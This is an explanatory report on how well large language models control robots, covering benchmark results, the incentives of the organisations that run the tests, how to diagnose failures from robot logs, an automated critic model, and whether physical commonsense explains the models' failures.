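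About half of the hardest tasks by November 2027 therefore seems a more sensible central guess than nine in ten, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include both of Playground's figures. A useful early check will be whether the next major model again raises the odds of success several-fold on tests finished before its release, such as Ember-0 and RoboDojo-RC.

### Do the labs now train their models for robots?

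Playground believes the jump comes from AI companies fine-tuning their models specifically for robot use. Language models usually control robots by writing code, so better coders should be better controllers, and this mostly holds across 21 models, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding ability predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 rating points above a trend fitted to 13 models released before October, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. Adjusting for general intelligence as well hardly changes these gaps.

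Two pairs of models make the point more concretely:

| From older to newer model | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 |

Gemini improved more at coding than GPT-6.2 Astra did but gained much less with robots. So something other than coding improved in Astra, and robot training is an obvious candidate. OpenAI also has a reason to train for robotics, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will build humanoid robots, according to 虎嗅网.

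But the data fit other explanations equally well. Williams recounts that people tried GPT-6 Astra on robots when it came out because OpenAI had shown it building 3D models of houses and car transmissions. Better training on images, 3D design or operating a computer could improve a robot controller without any robot recordings. The models may also have trained on descriptions of the benchmark from the web. Playground concedes that its public results can't yet identify the cause, and a trend line through 13 models is weak evidence of what happens inside two companies.

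Some deliberate robot training seems likely but is unproven. A cleaner test would compare the models on spatial problems without robots, such as judging distances in photographs. If GPT-6.2 Astra is as far above the trend on those problems, general spatial skill explains the jump. If its lead appears only with robots, Playground is probably right.

Whether a model was trained on robot data affects how to read "zero-shot". Zhang and colleagues' definition of LLM as policy excludes robot-specific fine-tuning done for the evaluation, so a company could train a model on a million robot recordings beforehand and it would still qualify. The result would be just as useful to someone with a robot, but it would no longer show that general knowledge is enough for physical control. It would also change the forecast, because gains from a first round of robot training might come quickly and then slow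 down when the easily available recordings run out.

### Who runs the tests

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has something to sell or promote. Toloka sells evaluations as well as data. Playground reports the acceleration on the same page where it invites developers to have their models evaluated. XDOF supplies infrastructure for robots, and OpenAI's developer account and its president, Greg Brockman, both publicized the Ember-0 result. Anthropic staff, Berman and colleagues, ran the July 2026 tests in which Claude models came out ahead in several experiments. Williams notes that the person behind the Golden Gate Bridge painting works on robotics at OpenAI.

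Robocurve is a two-person company founded in 2026 and backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to its Y Combinator page, it wants AI developers to submit their models for testing, and its founders say that "whoever builds the trusted measure of robot capability becomes the reference everyone relies on." That goal gives the company a reason to be accurate, because a tester that inflates its clients' results loses its value as a reference. It also gives the company a reason to publish quickly, while a new model is in the news. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation and releases its testing software openly, so others can repeat the trials.

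Academic testers have a stake too. Several of Zhang's co-authors belong to the team that runs RoboDojo, and a surprising result brings attention to a benchmark. Such interests more often affect which tasks a tester picks, when the results appear and which figure goes in the headline than whether the numbers are correct. Robocurve's 2 of 20 and Zhang and colleagues' long list of failed tasks are reassuring, because a tester who only wanted good publicity would have left them out.

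It also matters who runs the tests. On some leaderboards the organizers test every model themselves, and on others developers submit their own results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes in-house testing as in many ways the gold standard because developers can't game it, whereas the RoboArena leaderboard was briefly gamed. But organizers can test only a few models, and some of those may be their own. On the NVIDIA leaderboard that the essay discusses, the newest NVIDIA model ranked first. Open leaderboards cover many more policies but make fewer comparisons for each, so their rankings are less certain.

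For a purchase or safety decision, the best remedy is to repeat the test on the robot and objects in question. Twenty attempts at the actual job take a day or two and cost about $20 in tokens at Robocurve's prices or $100 at Toloka's. Even if the robot succeeds in all 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so it takes several hundred attempts to show that the robot fails no more than once in a hundred tries.

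## Diagnosing why a task fails

Running a task twenty times shows how often a robot fails at it, but to fix the robot you have to find where each failed attempt first went wrong. The final scene is a poor guide, because a glass on the floor may be the result of a bad grasp four motions earlier, or of a wrong position estimate before that.

### Six questions to ask of the log

For every motion, the log should contain the model's note, the target it commanded, any error message, the arrival check, the finger opening and the pictures taken afterwards. It's worth saving all the pictures, even if the software drops old ones from the model's input. Someone can then read the log from the start with these questions:

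| Question | Evidence in the log | Sign that the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have the right goal? | Its first notes, compared with the written success condition | The plan would fail even if every motion worked |
| Did it choose the right object? | The object named in the note, and the object nearest the target coordinates | The note names the left glass and the coordinates belong to the right one |
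| Did it have the right position? | The arrival check and the next picture | The gripper landed within a few millimetres of its target but beside the object |
| Was the grasp workable? | The finger opening after closing and again after the first lift | The fingers closed fully, or the gap shrank during the lift |
| Was the path clear? | Rejected targets, large arrival errors, objects that moved between pictures | The arm stopped well short, or a neighbouring object shifted |
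| Did the model notice the result? | The next note, compared with the next picture | The note describes carrying an object that is still on the table |

The fault to fix is usually the first failed check that the model didn't correct, because later steps depend on earlier ones. A grasp, for example, is unlikely to work at the wrong position. Suppose the robot drops a round glass, 6 cm wide, while carrying it. Before the grasp, the arm stopped only 2 mm from where the model sent it, but the fingers then closed to a gap of 3.3 cm. Narrow fingers stop at that gap if they close 2.5 cm from the centre of the glass. The robot therefore dropped the glass because the model chose the wrong grasp position, and carrying it more slowly would probably not have helped.

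An experimenter can confirm a suspected fault by correcting only that part of the task and running the same layout again. For a position error, they enter the measured coordinates, and for a grasp error, they put the object in the gripper by hand. Because a second try can succeed by luck, the test needs several runs with the correction and several without.

The last question needs the most care because the model's own account can be wrong. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a RoboDojo episode in which GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. Astra concluded that a mug was hanging because its handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's image. It never checked that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, although it had noticed that the episode hadn't ended.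 It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart.

### AgentRoboCritic

Astra's RoboDojo episodes alone contain 105,429 actions, too many for people to read. *AgentRoboCritic* (November 2026) automates this. The model controlling the robot must write a note with each action, such as "close on the purple block". A second model, also Astra, then judges whether the action achieved what the note intended. It gets the task, the note, the command and pictures from before and after the action, plus pictures of the first lift if the action was a grasp. It isn't told whether the episode succeeded. For each failed action, it picks a failure type from a codebook.

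To check the critic, people labelled 400 actions using the same information it had. Astra agreed with them on success or failure for 79% of the actions, while a critic that always answered "failed" would have agreed on 66%. Astra also chose the same failure type for 81% of the failed actions, and its full answer matched theirs on 71% of all 400. When the annotators looked again at the disagreements, they accepted most of Astra's answers, which raised agreement above 90%. They could see its answers while doing this, so 71% is the safer figure.

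Astra doesn't seem to have been lenient in judging its own actions. It passed 19 of the 264 actions that people had marked as failed, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 75. Without the notes, Astra's accuracy in telling success from failure fell to 25%, because it called most actions impossible to judge.

The critic sorted 12,163 failed actions from 12 benchmarks as follows:

| Type of failure | Example | Share of failures | Repaired later in the episode |
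|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The fingers close beside the coin | 54% | 64% |
| Interference | The forearm knocks over a neighbouring stack | 22% | 59% |
| Alignment | The plug stays beside its socket | 16% | 36% |
| Incomplete motion | The arm stops short | 6% | 68% |
| Effect | A scraper touches the surface but removes nothing | 2% | 30% |
| Choice | The model writes "press key 3" and presses key 7 | 0.2% | 86% |

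RoboDojo accounted for 82% of these failures, so the shares mostly reflect RoboDojo. On two tight-insertion benchmarks where Astra had only camera input, alignment accounted for 75% and 86% of the failures.

Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the fingers closed, usually because they pinched an edge or closed just beside or above the object. Another 9.5% were actions such as lifting or carrying with a gripper that was already empty, which a simple check of the finger opening could have caught.

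*AgentRoboCritic* counts a choice error only when Astra's action doesn't match its note, so the tiny share of choice errors does not support the paper's conclusion that Astra reliably understands what to act on. If the task requires key 3 but Astra writes "press key 7" and presses it, the critic finds no error. A quarter of the episodes in which the critic found no failed action still failed, and on RoboDojo 37% did. Wrong goals could explain some of these failures, as could failed actions that the critic missed. To answer the first two questions in the log, a person still has to compare the notes with the task.

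### How small errors add up

If a task has ten steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work in 0.95¹⁰ of attempts, or about 60%. To get to 90%, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

This assumes that one failed step ends the attempt. If the model repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, then for *n* steps that each work with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is

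$$P = \big[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,\big]^n$$

Across the 12 benchmarks, Astra repaired 58% of its failed actions by the end of the episode. At that rate (*r* = 0.58), the ten-step job succeeds 81% of the time instead of 60%. Astra repaired 36% of alignment failures, and at that rate the job succeeds 72% of the time.

On RoboDojo, Astra took about 50 actions per episode, and about one in ten of those actions failed. If the failures were independent and any one of them ended the episode, Astra would succeed in less than 1% of episodes, but it succeeded in 22%. It did better partly because it could recover from failures, and 62% of its successful episodes contained at least one failed action. The failures were also clustered. Roughly one episode in seven had none, and the rest had six on average.

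A success rate averaged over all steps can hide a weak step. Suppose nine steps each work 99% of the time and the tenth, an insertion, works half the time. The whole task then succeeds in 46% of attempts. Making the nine easy steps perfect would raise that to 50%, while raising the insertion to 90% would bring it to 82%. Counting how many attempts fail at each step takes an afternoon and shows which step to work on.

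Recovering from a mistake also takes time, and the mistake must be reversible. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra reached 81.9% success on RoboDojo with the tenfold step limit described earlier and demonstrations studied beforehand. It completed about three quarters of the episodes it had left unfinished at the normal limit, with the largest gains on precision tasks, but episodes took more than three hours on average. The extra steps did not help once liquid had spilled on the table. In another episode, Astra put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, but pulled the headphones off their stand when it went back to adjust an earcup.

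### Where Astra beat the trained policies and where it lost

In the September 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, Astra and the trained policies failed at very different tasks. These are success rates on RoboDojo, with the best of the 40 trained policies for each task:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| `push_T` (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 60% | 0.7% |
| `arrange_largest_number` | 60% | 4.7% |
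| `align_blocks` | 50% | 0% |
| `solve_equation` | 40% | 0% |
| `make_kong` | 0% | 90% |
| `build_tower` | 2% | 78.7% |
| `insert_tubes` | 0% | 59.3% |
| `play_tic_tac_toe` | 0% | 58.7% |
| `pour_balls_into_vase` | 4% | 46% |

Some of the tasks in the upper half need a little reasoning, such as working out the largest number, and the trained policies are bad at that. But reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra surely knows how to play tic-tac-toe and still didn't win that task. The tasks it won also forgive mistakes. If Astra pushes the T-shaped block too far, the block is still flat on the table and Astra can push it back. Other tasks are less forgiving, because a tube has to fit its hole and balls that miss the vase roll away.

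This is a better dividing line than contact itself, since `push_T` consists almost entirely of contact. It also explains why Astra toppled the tower in `build_tower`. Each new block puts the earlier ones at risk, so a model that doesn't keep track of nearby objects can lose all its progress in one motion. In `insert_tubes`, the tube in the gripper blocked one wrist camera's view of the rack. Astra followed the general advice in its prompt and moved the other arm's camera to look, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts.

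Moving objects and two-handed work are harder to classify. Astra missed a moving target in `pick_from_conveyor_by_image` and scored 4 out of 100, counting partial credit, but it scored 62 on another conveyor task, `match_and_pick_from_conveyor`. It could hold a different object in each hand while sorting, but it failed when one hand had to pass something to the other in `sweep_blocks`, although the leading trained policies hardly did better on that task. It seems able to use two arms at once but to struggle when one arm's motion has to fit the other's.

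### Is "physical commonsense" the missing ingredient?

Zhang and colleagues describe Astra's physical failures as a lack of physical commonsense. They took the term from Andy Zeng's January 2026 essay for Generalist AI, *physical commonsense*, which defines it as "an intuition for forces, friction, compliance, and uncertainty". For example, people taking a book from a tightly packed shelf nudge its neighbours aside without thinking, to make room for their fingers. Zeng argues that a model can't learn this from the internet, because text and pictures don't let it catch a slipping object or see the consequences of its own actions. His proposed remedy is a great many recordings of people handling objects by touch and reflex. Generalist AI builds the handheld devices that make such recordings and trains robot models on them, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

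Astra's failures fit this account, but poor perception or a coarse interface would explain them equally well, and the tests by Zhang and colleagues can't distinguish between the three explanations.

The best evidence for missing physical knowledge is that trained policies build the tower about 80% of the time from the same three camera pictures, so the pictures contain enough information for a controller that has practised. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra also did much better on RoboDojo when it corrected the trained policy π0.5 than when it worked alone. π0.5 may have supplied the missing knowledge, but it also gave Astra a faster and finer way to move, so this result supports the interface explanation just as well.

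The grasp failures suggest a perception problem. In most of them, Astra chose the right object but narrowly missed it, which looks more like poor measurement than ignorance of how to hold things. Camera placement mattered on real robots too. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a single-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but its wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the vase and completed the task.

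To test the interface, the same study varied only the form of Astra's commands on RoboDojo. Astra's success rate was 9.7% when it sent joint angles, 15.6% when it sent one gripper pose per reply and 20.0% when it could send up to four poses at once. The format clearly matters, but these differences are small compared with the gap between Astra and the trained policies on the tasks where the policies did better.

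### Precision since September

In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (October 2026), Si, Bi and colleagues changed perception and interface together. Astra received the same colour pictures as before, but wrote short programs instead of single poses and could call a tool that outlines a named object and measures its position from several cameras. It had no trained motion policy. Success on the eight precision tasks rose from 4.0% to 37.3%, slightly above the 35.2% of the best trained policy on the public ranking. The average over all RoboDojo tasks more than doubled.

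This is strong evidence that Astra's precision failures in September did not come mainly from a lack of physical experience, because the new version had no more of it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new tool and how much from the programs, and Astra also ran at a higher reasoning setting and with a different prompt. Adding exact depth readings gained only another 3.7 points, so most of the remaining precision failures must have a cause other than misjudged distance.

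Other tasks didn't improve. `build_tower` stayed at 2% and `make_kong` at zero. Astra had solved `press_by_number` on five of ten layouts with direct commands, but it failed all 50 episodes with the programs. Si and colleagues haven't analysed these episodes, but they point out that the feedback didn't show whether a button press had registered.

The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* collects more results of this kind:

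- SpatialHarness keeps a simulated copy of the real scene and gives Astra extra views and object poses from it. Success at plugging in a real plug rose from 26.7% to 66.7%.
- VIA lets the model place a virtual gripper in the scene and inspect it before the real one moves. On six simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 25.0% to 73.3%.
- ReTrace saves corrections that worked as written instructions. On a real arm, Astra went from 0% to 80% at inserting a plug.
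- With images from touch sensors, Astra beat the best specialised policies by 23 points on one simulated benchmark of contact tasks and by 13 on another.

Without such help, Astra failed all 11 plug insertions that *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports across three real robots.

The ReTrace result counts against Zeng's argument that physical skill is hard to put into words, since a page of text was apparently enough to convey it. But the text may describe only one plug and one arm's consistent error, and a note such as "aim 2 mm further left" is closer to calibration than to intuition.

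### A test that could decide

The tower is now a better test than the plug, because neither the locating tool nor the programs helped with it. In a simulator, Astra could attempt the same ten layouts under four conditions: with its current setup, with the exact position of every block, with software that blocks any path through the tower, and with both additions. Ten layouts are enough because the gap to explain is large, from 2% to about 80%. If exact positions or the path check closes the gap, the fault was in perception or the interface. If Astra still topples the tower with both, missing physical knowledge is the most likely explanation.

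In an earlier test similar to the last condition, the Claude Opus 4.5 agent built by Tsui and colleagues never inserted the peg, even with exact positions and repeated tries, while a trained policy sometimes did. This supports Zeng's view, though Opus 4.5 dates from 2025.

The test should also be reversed, with a trained policy that builds the tower working under Astra's restrictions and getting new pictures only after each motion of about two seconds. If its success collapses as well, Astra's failures are weak evidence about its knowledge. A simpler check, which needs no robot, is to show Astra a picture of the half-built tower with a planned path drawn on it and ask which blocks will move. If Astra answers correctly and still sends the arm along that path, it has the knowledge but isn't using it when it chooses a motion.
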